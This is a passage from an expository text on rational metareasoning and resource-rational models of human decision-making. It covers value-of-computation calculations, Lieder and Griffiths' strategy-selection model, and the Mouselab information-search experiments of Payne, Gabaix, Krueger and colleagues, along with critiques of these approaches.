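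The same thing happens in a task that Callaway and colleagues used to test such rules. A program has to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price will go up or down. It gains 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong. Before predicting, it can give up points to see pieces of evidence, each of which favours one outcome. If it starts by treating every degree of bias in the evidence as equally likely, one piece makes its prediction right two times in three. Suppose that piece favours "up". A second piece will either favour "up" too or produce a tie, and either way the program can do no better than predict "up". The single-step rule therefore stops after one piece, however few points the next one requires. With three pieces, the program would be right 70% of the time, and its expected score would rise from 0.33 to 0.40 points, before subtracting the points given up for evidence.

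Hay and colleagues proved that someone who follows the rule may stop too early but will never go on too long, because whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy does too. Decision analysts often accept this error. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, note that analysts choosing the next test usually assume only one more will follow, because working through every possible sequence of tests is intractable.

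### Planning a sequence of computations

To avoid the error, a program has to plan its thinking several steps ahead. Researchers describe this as a *meta-level Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each action moves the decision maker from one state to another and brings some reward or cost. In the meta-level version:

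- The states are beliefs, such as "B is worth 48 on average, and one amount is still hidden".
- The actions are the available computations, plus "stop", which ends the thinking and takes whichever option then looks best.
- The transition probabilities say how likely each computation is to lead to each new belief.
- The reward is the negative cost of each computation and, on stopping, the expected value of the best-looking option.

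A *policy* specifies an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. In this setting, the VOC of a computation is the improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the expected cost of the whole sequence.

When there are few states, a program can find the best policy by *backward induction*, which means starting from the last possible decision and working back. The table does this for the two hidden amounts, at a cost of 0.6 per check:

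| Current belief | Value of stopping | Value of checking once more | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount is +8, B averages 48 | 50 | ½ × 56 + ½ × 50 − 0.6 = 52.4 | Check |
| One amount is −8, B averages 32 | 50 | 50 − 0.6 = 49.4 | Stop |
| Nothing known, B averages 40 | 50 | ½ × 52.4 + ½ × 50 − 0.6 = 50.6 | Check |

The first check has a VOC of 0.6, though a single-step rule would give −0.6. The best policy is to check one amount, give up if it is −8, and check the other if it is +8. This takes 1.5 checks on average, so the search is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than 1. A person who had to pay for both checks in advance should do so only if each cost less than 0.75. Stigler's car buyer gained in the same way by deciding after each quotation whether to ask for another.

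The best policy can sometimes run for a very long time. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can simulate the second option, but each simulation deducts a fixed amount from the payoff. If that amount is small enough, the best policy is to keep simulating until successes or failures are clearly ahead. Whenever the two counts are level, the program has the same information it had at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is, however many simulations have already been run. A run of ties can therefore push the total deduction above what the decision was worth, and someone who spends a whole evening on a small choice may have made no mistake at any point. On average, though, the number of simulations cannot exceed the value of perfect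 information divided by the deduction for each one.

Backward induction quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible beliefs grows. In a task of predicting one of two outcomes, Callaway and colleagues allowed at most 29 pieces of evidence. Each belief consisted of two counts, so there were only 465 possible states. With two counts for each of five options, the same limit would allow about 636 million states. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies have therefore used approximate solutions or kept to small problems.

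Callaway and colleagues developed their own method for approximating the value of computation (VOC). The benefit of a computation and whatever follows it must be at least the benefit of that computation alone, and at most the benefit of knowing everything. In the example with two hidden amounts, these limits are 0 and 1.5. Both are much easier to calculate than the true value, so the program estimates the VOC as a weighted average of such quantities minus a cost term. It finds good weights by trying different ones over many practice decisions. In the prediction task, this method came within about 5% of the best possible score at every cost of computation. It beat the single-step rule by 20% on average at costs where more than one piece of evidence was worth having.

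### Predicting which strategy will pay

Psychologists took up this theory as a possible answer to how people choose a strategy. In their 2017 model, Lieder and Griffiths treat using a whole strategy as one large computation, and assume that its main cost is the *opportunity cost of time*, meaning what the person could have gained by spending that time on something else:

VOC(strategy, problem) ≈ expected utility of the outcome − γ × expected time

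Here γ (gamma) is the value of a unit of time, and *utility* is how much the person values the outcome. This puts effort and accuracy in one unit, which the simulations of Payne, Bettman and Johnson had not done. To illustrate, suppose the best option is worth $2 more than a random pick and a person's time is worth one cent a second. Participants in the timing study took about 48 seconds to use the weighted additive rule and 19 seconds to use the lexicographic rule. Combining these times with the accuracy scores from the 1986 simulation, for problems without dominated options, gives:

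| Attribute weights | Weighted additive rule | Lexicographic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | $2.00 − $0.48 = $1.52 | $1.80 − $0.19 = $1.61 |
| Similar | $2.00 − $0.48 = $1.52 | $1.34 − $0.19 = $1.15 |

The quick rule is better when the weights are spread out, and the thorough one is better when they are similar. If the person's time were worth three cents a second, the quick rule would be better in both cases. The two studies used different sets of problems, so the amounts are only illustrative.

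A person can't look up these numbers before deciding. In the model, she predicts them from features of the problem that are easy to notice, such as the number of options or how widely the probabilities are spread. For each strategy *s*, the predictions are weighted sums:

expected utility = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

expected time = *v*₁*f*₁ + *v*₂*f*₂ + …

The *f*s are the features, and the weights *w* and *v* measure how much each feature matters for that strategy. For the weighted additive rule, for example, the number of options should have a large weight in predicting time. When an outcome is either right or wrong, the model predicts the probability of being right, using a formula that keeps it between 0 and 1.

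The person learns the weights from experience. After each decision she knows which strategy she used, what the problem looked like, how long she took and how well the decision turned out. The model updates the weights by *Bayesian regression*, which starts with a range of plausible values for each weight and narrows it as results come in. She also learns which features are worth attending to. The model estimates γ from the rewards she has been earning per unit of time, starting from a guess that counts as much as one minute of experience. Because the model predicts time and utility separately, someone whose time becomes more valuable can switch to quicker strategies without relearning how each strategy performs.

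Someone who always used the strategy with the highest predicted VOC might never find out that another works better. The model avoids this by *Thompson sampling*. Before each decision, it draws a random value for each weight from the distribution of values that are still plausible, calculates each strategy's VOC from these values, and uses the strategy with the highest result. Suppose a person expects a familiar strategy to earn 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a little-used one to earn 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both distributions are bell-shaped, she will try the little-used strategy about four times in ten. If experience confirms the 1.5 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.1, she will use it about one time in four. The same person may therefore choose different strategies for identical problems without being careless, especially while she is still learning.

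The model requires little computation at the moment of choice. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a simple neural network could compute the weighted sums in one pass and select the highest, and estimate that the brain might do this within a fraction of a second. They tested the model on tasks from sorting lists to mental arithmetic and compared it with theories in which people learn only how well each strategy works on average or on a given type of problem.

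### Resource-rational analysis

The 2017 model still needs a list of strategies to choose from. In a wider programme, Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, try to derive the strategies themselves. They call a way of thinking *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity. Of all the procedures a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one for a situation has the highest value of:

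expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

The analysis has five steps. Researchers first describe the problem that a mental ability solves. Second, they assume a set of basic mental operations and how much time and effort each one takes. Third, they work out which procedure using these operations best balances benefit against time and effort. Fourth, they compare that procedure with what people do. Finally, if the two differ, they can revise their assumptions about the problem or the mind and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

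Suppose one of two buttons pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. Pressing the better one every time would earn the most, but people often press it on only about 70% of trials. Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis by Vul and colleagues of someone who imagines the outcome a few times before acting, then presses the button that paid off more often in those imagined outcomes. Someone who imagined the outcome only once would press the better button about 70% of the time. Imagining it once is also the best policy over a long series of choices when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining, because the time saved allows more choices. When more is at stake, imagining more outcomes is worthwhile, and people do choose the better button more often as the money increases.

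The programme has also produced a strategy that psychologists had not thought of, a cross between satisficing and a lexicographic rule. It came from a computer search for the best way to choose between gambles in Mouselab. A person using it looks only at what each gamble pays in the most probable outcome, and takes the first gamble whose payoff is high enough. The search selected this strategy for problems where the stakes are low and one outcome is much more probable than the others. According to Lieder and Griffiths, a later experiment found that people use it on those problems.

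This resembles Stigler's advice to search until the next enquiry costs more than it saves, but Lieder and Griffiths point to two differences. Stigler counted the cost of collecting information, such as visits to shops, and they also count the effort of thinking about it. Stigler's buyer also has to work out how much to search, whereas in their theory people apply a rule that has mostly been worked out already through evolution, childhood development and a lifetime of learning.

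They also allow for limited experience. Nobody can have the best rule for a world she only partly knows, so the fair comparison is with the rule that does best on average across all the worlds consistent with her experience.

### Regress and intractability

The 2017 model avoids the regress problem by assuming that people learn to predict the value of computation (VOC) instead of calculating it. They predict it quickly, using weights learned from experience, so they never have to work out whether calculating the VOC is worth the effort.

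This is a good reply for frequent decisions but a weaker one for rare ones. Few people rent enough flats to learn much from flats alone. In the model, they can apply what they learned from other choices with similar features, but only if those features predict success in the same way. Lieder and Griffiths accept that new environments and infrequent situations are hard cases for their approach.

A further objection is that choosing computations well is harder than solving the original problem. The number of possible sequences of thoughts about a decision can be far larger than the number of options, so a brain that could find the best sequence could more easily have made the decision directly. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) report that one founder of rational metareasoning eventually abandoned it for this reason. Learning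 offers a solution here too, but earlier learning models relied on quantities that researchers had designed by hand, such as the limits in Callaway's 2017 method, and it was unclear how a brain could acquire them.

Chen and colleagues trained an artificial neural network without giving it such quantities. The network is *recurrent*, meaning its activity carries over from one moment to the next, which lets it keep track of what it has found. At each step it can take an outward action, such as choosing a snack, or a mental one, such as considering a particular snack. A mental action returns a noisy estimate of how good that snack is and slightly reduces the reward. Training adjusted the network's connections to maximize the reward from its choices minus these deductions. The researchers then fixed the connections, so the network could adapt to a new choice only through changes in its activity.

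The researchers compared the network with people who looked at two or three snacks before choosing one. The best policy in these tasks is to consider snacks whose value is still uncertain and to concentrate on the two that look best, since further thought about a clearly worse snack is unlikely to change the choice. Both the network and the people learned to do this. People tended to move their eyes to the snack they had looked at least, and with three snacks, they also looked less and less at the worst one as time went on. The researchers could read the network's estimate of each snack's value, and how precise that estimate was, almost perfectly from its internal activity, even though it had not been instructed to track either.

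The network's activity also showed the same patterns as recordings from monkeys choosing between two pictures. In the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in judging value, activity alternated between representing the values of the two options. It switched less often when the chosen option was more valuable, and more often when the monkey chose wrongly. When trained on a planning task, the network also reproduced some features of how people's eyes move when they plan.

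This largely answers the claim that no brain-like system could learn to choose its thoughts well. A network can learn a nearly optimal policy through trial and error, and then use it quickly. It is weaker evidence about how people acquired their policies. The researchers decided which mental actions the network could take and the penalty for each, and they trained and tested it on the same kind of task. A person has to discover which thoughts are available as well as when each is useful.

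### Whether the theory can be wrong

Almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about how much effort thinking takes. In the first example, where checking option B gains 10, a theorist can call someone rational for not checking by assuming that the effort outweighs the gain, or for checking by assuming that it doesn't.

A model that applies a single cost to many decisions is easier to refute than one that can set a new cost for each. Suppose someone makes a check that gains 10 and refuses an equally laborious one that gains 4. Her cost must lie between 4 and 10. If she then makes another equally laborious check that gains only 2, no single cost fits all three choices. The theorist can still keep the model by saying that she was less tired the third time. The prediction is therefore firm only to the extent that the researcher commits to a cost before seeing the data, and fitted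 models of search often leave the cost as a free parameter.

Lieder and Griffiths call the freedom to revise assumptions about mental limits "a double-edged sword". They argue that limits such as memory capacity and processing speed are real properties of the brain, so researchers should measure them separately. Where researchers can't do that, they should test the model on results they didn't use to fit it. But Lieder and Griffiths admit that these limits are still difficult to measure, which can make their models hard to falsify in practice. At worst, they say, the approach might offer only "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations" than older theories of rational choice.

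Several commentaries published with the 2020 paper took up this problem. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, object that the cost is time in studies of decisions, storage in studies of memory and the number of variables in studies of reasoning. They fear that this freedom leads to "just-so" stories, and propose using one limit everywhere, on how much information the mind can store or transmit. Theorists would then have less freedom, though they would still have to measure how large the limit is. Haas and Klein (2020), in *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, add that mental processes compete for shared resources. If so, the cost of a strategy depends on what else the person is doing, and a cost measured in a quiet laboratory may not apply to someone choosing a flat while looking after a child.

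Atmanspacher, Basieva and colleagues (2020) object that most of what people know is too vague for these calculations. Someone comparing houses that cost about $250,000 may be unable to say how much an $800 difference should matter, but is sure that $900,000 is too much. Simon had made a similar complaint about the theory of search. Averaging over all the worlds that fit a person's experience, as Lieder and Griffiths do, helps only if the theorist can list those worlds and say how likely each is.

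Another commentator, the philosopher Matteo Colombo, questions whether the theory can serve as a standard of rationality. In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality* (2020), he asks why anyone ought to meet that standard and when falling short of it counts as an error. The paper he comments on, also from 2020, predicts that people use shortcuts to choose their shortcuts and therefore miss the optimum somewhat. Colombo argues that unless the paper also specifies how far they may miss it, no particular lapse shows that they are irrational.

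In their response, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe resource-rational analysis as a methodological advance that extends rational models to the processes of thought and to differences between people. On this reading, the method produces hypotheses, and a poor match with behaviour counts against a particular hypothesis without refuting the method. This defence is reasonable, but a method that always allows another revision can't itself be evidence that people use their minds well. That evidence has to come from particular models in which the researcher fixed the penalties for computation in advance.

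Models of this kind can fail. In some experiments, people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and try to earn as many points per second as they can. The rewards and delays set by the experimenter determine how much evidence it is best to gather before answering. The 2020 paper reports that people gather more than that, although the usual complaint about human judgement is that people think too little. A theorist could explain this by adding a dislike of mistakes to the model, but would then have to test that assumption separately.

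### Where the two theories disagree

Resource-rational models and the adaptive decision-maker theory make many of the same predictions. Both predict that people will take shortcuts when time is short and work harder when more depends on the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers need situations where their predictions differ.

The theories differ on where strategies come from. Payne, Bettman and Johnson's theory explains how people choose from a repertoire of known strategies. Resource-rational analysis derives a strategy from the problem and the available mental operations, so it can predict strategies that nobody has listed beforehand. The cross between satisficing and a lexicographic rule was not among the ten rules in the 1986 simulation. There is evidence that people use it where it works best, which favours derived strategies over a fixed list. The 2017 model falls in between, because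 it keeps a given list and changes only how people choose from it.

The models also define effort differently. The early simulations counted elementary steps, whereas the 2017 model penalizes time. Suppose an experimenter makes every box in Mouselab take an extra second to open. Each strategy still has the same number of steps, but strategies that open many boxes now take much longer, so the 2017 model predicts a move towards shortcuts. It predicts the same move if a person can earn more per minute elsewhere. Counting steps alone predicts neither, though Payne and colleagues later simulated a penalty for delay as well. But a model that penalizes only time treats ten seconds of multiplying the same as ten seconds of waiting. The low correlation between response time and rated effort in the timing study suggests that people do not. The 2020 version adds a penalty for using mental resources,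 which would explain the difference but gives researchers another quantity to measure.

The 2017 model also predicts that people adjust their strategy to each problem. Suppose half of someone's decisions involve attributes of similar importance and half involve one attribute that matters far more than the rest, with some dominated options in both. In the 1986 simulation, equal weighting scored 0.89 on the first kind and 0.67 on the second, and the lexicographic rule scored 0.69 and 0.90. Someone who learns only which strategy works best on average will settle on the lexicographic rule and score about 0.80, while someone who notices which kind of problem she faces can switch between the two and score about 0.90. Payne, Bettman and Johnson also thought that people respond to such features, and the 2017 model adds an account of how people learn which features matter. The model differs more from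 theories that came after theirs, in which people learn which strategy suits an environment as a whole.

Models that choose one computation at a time also predict that what people look at next depends on what they have just found. With the two hidden amounts and a cost of 0.6 per check, someone following the best policy opens the second box after finding +8 in the first, but not after finding −8. Someone using the weighted additive rule opens both boxes whatever the first one holds, and someone who looks only one step ahead opens neither. All three usually choose A, so their choices would seldom distinguish them, but a record of which boxes they opened would.

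## Experiments that record which information people look up

Payne, Bettman and Johnson used such records to test whether people change strategy when the problem favours a different one. In a 1988 journal article, they reported two experiments alongside their 1986 simulation. In both experiments, students chose between gambles in Mouselab, with a time limit on half of the choices.

### Choosing against the clock

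Sixteen students at Duke University each made forty choices among four gambles. The gambles in a set had the same four outcomes with the same probabilities, and each gamble paid between one cent and $9.99 depending on the outcome, so the outcomes work like attributes and the probabilities like weights. On the screen, the top row of boxes held the probabilities and the next four rows held the payoffs, one gamble to a row. A box opened when the student moved the cursor into it and closed when the cursor left. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the forty choices at random and played the chosen gamble for real money.

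In half the sets the four probabilities were similar, such as 22%, 26%, 24% and 28%. In the other half they were spread out, such as 3%, 2%, 9% and 86%. Students saw each set twice, once with no time limit and once with 15 seconds. In pilot studies, people with no time limit had taken about 50 seconds.

Varying the spread of probabilities is a more revealing test than imposing a deadline. A deadline can force people to use shortcuts, but a wider spread only changes which shortcut is more accurate, from equal weighting to the lexicographic rule.

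These two shortcuts also lead people to open boxes in different orders, one gamble at a time for equal weighting and across the gambles on a single outcome for the lexicographic rule. Payne and colleagues measured the difference with a search-pattern index:

index = (moves within a gamble − moves within an outcome) ÷ (moves within a gamble + moves within an outcome)

A move within a gamble goes to another payoff of the same gamble, and a move within an outcome goes to the same outcome of another gamble. Other moves don't count toward the index. It is +1 for someone who moves only within gambles and −1 for someone who moves only within outcomes. A student who reads all four payoffs of the first gamble, then compares the last one with the same outcome in the other three gambles, makes three moves of each kind and scores 0.

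Payne and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten other students and a looser limit of 25 seconds. The table shows how each group responded to its time limit:

| | First group, no limit | First group, 15 seconds | Second group, no limit | Second group, 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds with a box open | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
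| Share of time on the most probable outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search-pattern index | −0.22 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both groups opened fewer boxes and spent less time on each. The first group also concentrated more on the most probable outcome, and the second group may have done so slightly. Only the first group's index changed, and the change was small.

The spread of the probabilities had a much larger effect. As it increased, the index fell from −0.12 to −0.37 in the first group and from 0.12 to −0.13 in the second. Both groups shifted towards comparing gambles on a single outcome when that became the more accurate shortcut, even though it was no easier than before.

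### Speeding up, filtering and switching

Payne and colleagues inferred from the results at the two time limits that people facing a deadline first speed up, then filter (concentrate on the most important information), and switch strategies only if that is still not enough. At 25 seconds people sped up and perhaps filtered a little, and at 15 seconds they seemed to do all three.

The evidence for the last step is weak. The fall in the index from −0.22 to −0.28 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test also treated the 640 choices almost as if they were independent, though they came from only 16 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Attention became more uneven across outcomes under the 15-second limit, but filtering alone would also produce that.

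No student faced both limits, so nobody observed one person going through the three steps in order. Even with no limit, the two groups' indices were 0.22 apart on the same problems, nearly four times the shift that the 15-second limit produced. The proposed order is a reasonable hypothesis, but differences between the 26 students could account for much of it. The evidence that students responded to the spread of probabilities is much stronger, because the response was large and appeared in both groups.

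Payne and colleagues also tested whether the changes in search led to better choices. They scored each choice by its expected value, with 0 for a random pick and 1 for the best gamble. Over the first twenty choices, students in the first group scored 0.63 with no time limit and 0.33 with a 15-second limit. Over the last twenty, they scored 0.61 and 0.63, so with practice the time limit no longer lowered their scores.

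In those later choices, searching gamble by gamble was associated with better results in three of the four conditions. The exception was when probabilities were spread out and students had a 15-second limit. There, students who compared gambles on one outcome tended to do better, and the simulation also favoured this kind of search. However, the correlation was only −0.20 and not statistically significant, so it adds little evidence.

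### Looking one step ahead

Someone who searches adaptively could still look up far too much or too little. To judge that, researchers need a model that specifies what the person should look up next and when to stop. The economists Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues compared two such models in *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006). In one, the person plans the whole search optimally. In the other, which they call *directed cognition*, the person treats each lookup as if it were the last, much like the single-step rule in metareasoning.

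Their first experiment did not use Mouselab. In one game, a student had three projects to choose from. One paid $1 for certain, one had a 9% chance of paying $21, and one had a 76% chance of paying $10. The student could spend $1 to find out whether a risky project would pay, and could then take it or keep looking.

Directed cognition compares each risky project with the certain $1. Checking the long shot has an expected gain of 0.09 × $20 − $1, or $0.80. Checking the likelier project has an expected gain of 0.76 × $9 − $1, or $5.84, so directed cognition checks that project first.

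The optimal plan starts with the long shot. To find it, Gabaix and colleagues calculate how good an alternative would have to be before checking a project stopped being worthwhile. This value is the prize minus the fee divided by the chance of winning:

- Long shot: $21 − $1 ÷ 0.09 = $9.89
- Likelier project: $10 − $1 ÷ 0.76 = $8.68

The best plan is to start with the long shot, which is the project with the higher value. If it fails, the student can still try for the $10. But a student who has already found the $10 has no reason to check the long shot, because a 9% chance of gaining another $11 is worth 99 cents and the check costs $1.

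Each of 129 students played ten games of this kind, and the two models' first moves differed in five of them. In those five, 63% of first moves followed directed cognition and 34% followed the optimal plan. In four of the other games, the first move in both models was the project less likely to pay, and between 67% and 74% of students started with it, so they were not simply choosing the project most likely to pay.

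The result still does not show that students calculated the gain from one more step. In all ten games, the directed cognition model predicts that people will first check the risky project with the higher average payoff. Students could make the same first move by comparing the average payoffs, without calculating the gain from checking.

Departing from the optimal plan also cost very little. In the game above, the optimal plan earns $7.11 on average after fees and directed cognition earns $7.03. In the other four games, the same calculation gives a loss of 2 to 10 cents. People evidently did not plan optimally, but if planning takes any effort, the effort may not have been worth a few cents. The experiment is therefore evidence against full optimality, but not against resource-rational models.

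### A larger table

For their second experiment, Gabaix and colleagues built a problem too large for anyone to solve optimally. The Mouselab screen showed eight goods with ten attributes each, and a student who chose a good received the sum of its attributes in cents. The first attribute was visible from the start. The others were hidden in boxes, and their values varied less the further right they were, so the boxes on the right mattered least. In the main part, 388 students had 25 minutes to play as many of these games as they liked, so time spent on one game had an opportunity cost.

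An optimal plan for this problem would have to keep track of 17 quantities at once. Directed cognition needs only two for each good. One is the gap *x* between its expected value and that of its best rival. The other is σ (sigma), the standard deviation of what the student would learn by opening more of its boxes. The expected benefit of opening them is:

benefit = σφ(*x*/σ) − |*x*|Φ(−|*x*|/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. The benefit is largest, at about 0.4σ, when the good and its rival have the same estimated value, and it shrinks as the gap widens. Gabaix and colleagues give the example of a good whose estimated value is 51 cents below the leader's. Opening three of its boxes would reveal information with a standard deviation of 63.2 cents, so the expected benefit is 7.5 cents, or 2.5 cents a box.

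In the directed cognition model, a person opens the boxes with the highest benefit per box and moves to the next game when that benefit falls below the cost of the time. Gabaix and colleagues calculated this cost without fitting it to the searches, so the search data could show that the model was wrong. Students could expect to earn about $7.50 in the 25 minutes, or half a cent a second, and took about a second to open a box, which makes the cost 0.49 cents a box.

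The model did, however, underestimate how much students would search. It predicted that they would open 15.6 boxes per game, but they opened 26.1. They would have earned more by opening fewer boxes per game and playing more games.

It did much better at predicting which games would get the most attention. Across 160 different games, the correlation between predicted and actual numbers of boxes was 0.66. The correlation was close to zero for three versions of satisficing and −0.39 for elimination by aspects. However, these rival models were simple. The version of elimination by aspects, for instance, used the same cutoff for every attribute.

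When students stopped looking is also evidence against satisficing. They were slightly more likely to stop when the best good they had found so far was worth more, but the expected benefit of looking further had more than four times as much influence. They were also more likely to stop the more boxes they had opened, which is a crude but sensible way to avoid spending too long on one game.

People searched less selectively than the directed cognition model predicted. In another part of the experiment, each game had its own time limit of 10 to 49 seconds. The model predicted that students would open fewer than one box on average for each of the two goods with the lowest visible values, but they opened two or three. When students had 25 minutes to divide among the games as they liked, they opened more boxes in games where looking was worth more, but the number varied only about half as much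 from game to game as the model predicted.

### Strategies derived by computer

Researchers specified the directed cognition rule themselves. Gul, Krueger and colleagues (2018) presented an early attempt to derive strategies instead. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger experiment under the same title, *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*. The journal version is *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024).

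Krueger and colleagues' Mouselab task had six gambles and four possible outcomes, with the probabilities in view. Participants gave up a fixed number of points to open each box, which then stayed open. The researchers treated the task as a meta-level decision process, in which each click updates the estimated mean and variance of one gamble. They had a computer search for the best policy using Callaway and colleagues' approximate method, without giving it any strategies. They then sorted the resulting patterns of clicks into groups.

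The formula for the benefit of looking shows why shortcuts emerge. Suppose that payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 75 points, that one outcome has a probability of 80% and another 5%, and that each click deducts 4 points. Opening a box for the 80% outcome typically changes the expected value of its gamble by 0.8 × 75, or 60 points, and can be worth up to 24 points. Opening a box for the 5% outcome typically changes it by less than 4 points and is worth at most 1.5. That is less than the click deducts, so the searcher looks only at the most probable outcome.

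The same numbers determine when the searcher should stop. If the best payoff so far is 50, that gamble is worth 40 points on average, and looking at the next one is worth about 9 points. If the best payoff is 100, looking at the next gamble is worth only about 2.5 points, which is less than the fee. The searcher should therefore accept the first payoff that reaches a threshold set by the fee.

This strategy is the cross between satisficing and the lexicographic rule that Lieder and Griffiths described in 2020. The computer also arrived at two familiar strategies, the weighted additive rule and the lexicographic rule. A fourth strategy, which was new, starts with the payoffs for the most probable outcome, then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

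Krueger and colleagues compared these strategies with the behaviour of 2,368 people recruited online, who made twenty choices each. There were fifty versions of the task, which differed in the stakes, the spread of the probabilities and the cost of a click. People's clicks fell into the same four groups, plus a fifth in which people chose without opening anything. The mix of strategies changed with the task in mostly the expected directions:

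- With higher stakes, people relied less on the cross with satisficing and more on the strategy that also checks a second outcome.
- When one outcome was much more probable than the rest, people used the lexicographic rule more.
- As clicks became more expensive, people turned from the more thorough strategies to the cross with satisficing.

The charge for each click had by far the largest effect on how much people searched. Raising the charge from zero to one point reduced the number of clicks by one standard deviation, while doubling the stakes increased it by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The spread of the probabilities had no reliable effect on how many boxes people opened, though it did affect which ones.

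The new strategies are defined broadly, which weakens the evidence that people use them. A choice counted as the hybrid with satisficing if the person opened one to five boxes, all for the most probable outcome, and the last box had the highest payoff of those opened. Anyone who opened a single box for that outcome and stopped fits this definition, whatever the payoff. These people may have stopped because the payoff met their threshold, or just because they wanted to finish.

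### Where people fell short

On average, people earned 57% as many points as the derived policy. Krueger and colleagues traced 63% of this gap to people using the wrong strategy for the problem. More than half of that share arose when people chose without looking up any information, though they should have looked. About 7% of the gap came from using the right strategy badly, and another 7% from failing to take the gamble that looked best on the information they had.

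The remaining 23% may not be a mistake. People made 3.8 fewer clicks per choice than the derived policy, which would be right if clicking and reading took effort beyond the fee. Some of the blind choices could be right for the same reason. The derived policy also includes the fee for each click but not the time. Participants received 50 cents plus an average bonus of $3.25 for about ten minutes, and someone with other paid work to do might sensibly finish early.

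Krueger and colleagues found that people searched too little, whereas Gabaix and colleagues found that they searched too much. People also searched too much in some of the simulated stock markets that Bröder and Newell review, where they usually bought more facts than a lexicographic rule needs. In one of these experiments, 38% of participants kept buying a fact that did not help predict which share was better.

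A hidden cost of looking would explain the first result but makes the other two harder to explain. Part of the excess searching that Gabaix and colleagues found may come from their standard, which looks only one step ahead and so can stop too early. But they also found that students would have earned more by searching less, so the standard doesn't explain all of the excess. Bröder and Newell suggest that people feel safer with all the information and have to learn that they can ignore some of it. Online workers in a hurry may not feel this way. Across these experiments, people look at less when looking costs more, but no single cost of looking accounts for how much they look at.

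### Whether the boxes distort the search

The psychologists Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch object that Mouselab may create the behaviour it is supposed to record. Because it shows information one box at a time, it forces people to search slowly and step by step. If people could see everything at once, they might take in many facts together and combine them automatically. Bröder and Newell cite one possible model of this process, a network in which all the facts jointly influence the decision until the network settles on the option that fits them best.

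If this is right, counting reads, multiplications and additions overstates the effort of weighing everything up. An experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, which Bröder and Newell review, gives the objection some support. People chose between shares while counting how often the number nine occurred in a stream of digits. If combining facts took much mental capacity, this extra task should have led more people to use the lexicographic rule. Instead, only 26% used that rule with the extra task, compared with 60% without it.

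The lexicographic rule earned slightly more in this market, so Bröder and Newell conclude that the counting made it harder to work out which strategy earned most, rather than harder to combine the facts. But their experiments used at most three options and six facts, and almost all the facts were yes-or-no. The weighted additive rule may still be laborious with eight flats and exact rents, as it was with six candidates in the timing study by Bettman and colleagues. When people had to recall the facts from memory, a demanding second task did push them towards the lexicographic rule.

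Payne and colleagues had defended Mouselab by estimating that moving the mouse between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so people would spend most of their time deciding where to look. They based the estimate on Fitts's law, which predicts how long a movement takes from the distance and the size of the target. This addresses the complaint that the mouse is slow, but not that people can see only one number at a time and must remember the rest. Krueger and colleagues reduced the burden on memory by leaving boxes open. Gabaix and colleagues had considered this but rejected it because people could then open many boxes mechanically and think about them later, which would hide what they were attending to.

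Another defence, which Gabaix and colleagues cite, is that Mouselab has little effect on people's final choices, though people can search differently and still make the same choice. Gabaix and colleagues accept that Mouselab users tend to start at the top left and work from left to right. In their larger experiment, students nearly always opened the most informative remaining box in a row first. Since that box was also the next one to the right, this is weak evidence that the students were weighing costs and benefits.

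The objection affects some results more than others. Students in the first Duke experiment used the same boxes whether the probabilities were similar or spread out, so the boxes alone cannot explain why they searched differently. The effect of the deadline is more doubtful. With a 15-second limit, students opened an average of 16.7 boxes, counting any they reopened, on a screen that held 20. Some might have considered all the information if it had been visible at once.

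### Inferring a strategy from the record

A record of which information a person looked up is most conclusive about what that person did not do. For example, someone who never opened the boxes for the second outcome cannot have weighed the information in them.

Different strategies can leave the same record, so the record does not always show which one a person used. Elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule both begin with the most important attribute of every option, and if only one option survives the first cutoff, a person using either rule opens the same boxes. The final choice does not always identify the strategy either. In the larger experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, when each game had its own time limit, directed cognition correctly predicted 54% of final choices. A rule of opening boxes column by column predicted 51%, and a row-by-row rule predicted 53%. Guessing would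 have been right 13% of the time.

Different search patterns can also produce the same average. An index of −0.28 could mean that every student leaned slightly towards comparing gambles on one outcome, or that students searched purely in that way on 64% of choices and purely gamble by gamble on the other 36%. In the second case, the move from −0.22 to −0.28 under the deadline would mean that students changed strategy on only three choices in every hundred. The wider spread of probabilities would have changed their strategy on about one choice in eight.

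The index also depends on the shape of the table. In a table of four gambles and four outcomes, someone who opens payoffs at random averages about 0. With six gambles and four outcomes, as in Krueger and colleagues' task, there are more boxes to move to within an outcome than within a gamble, so random clicking gives about −0.25. A negative index therefore doesn't prove that the person was comparing gambles on purpose.

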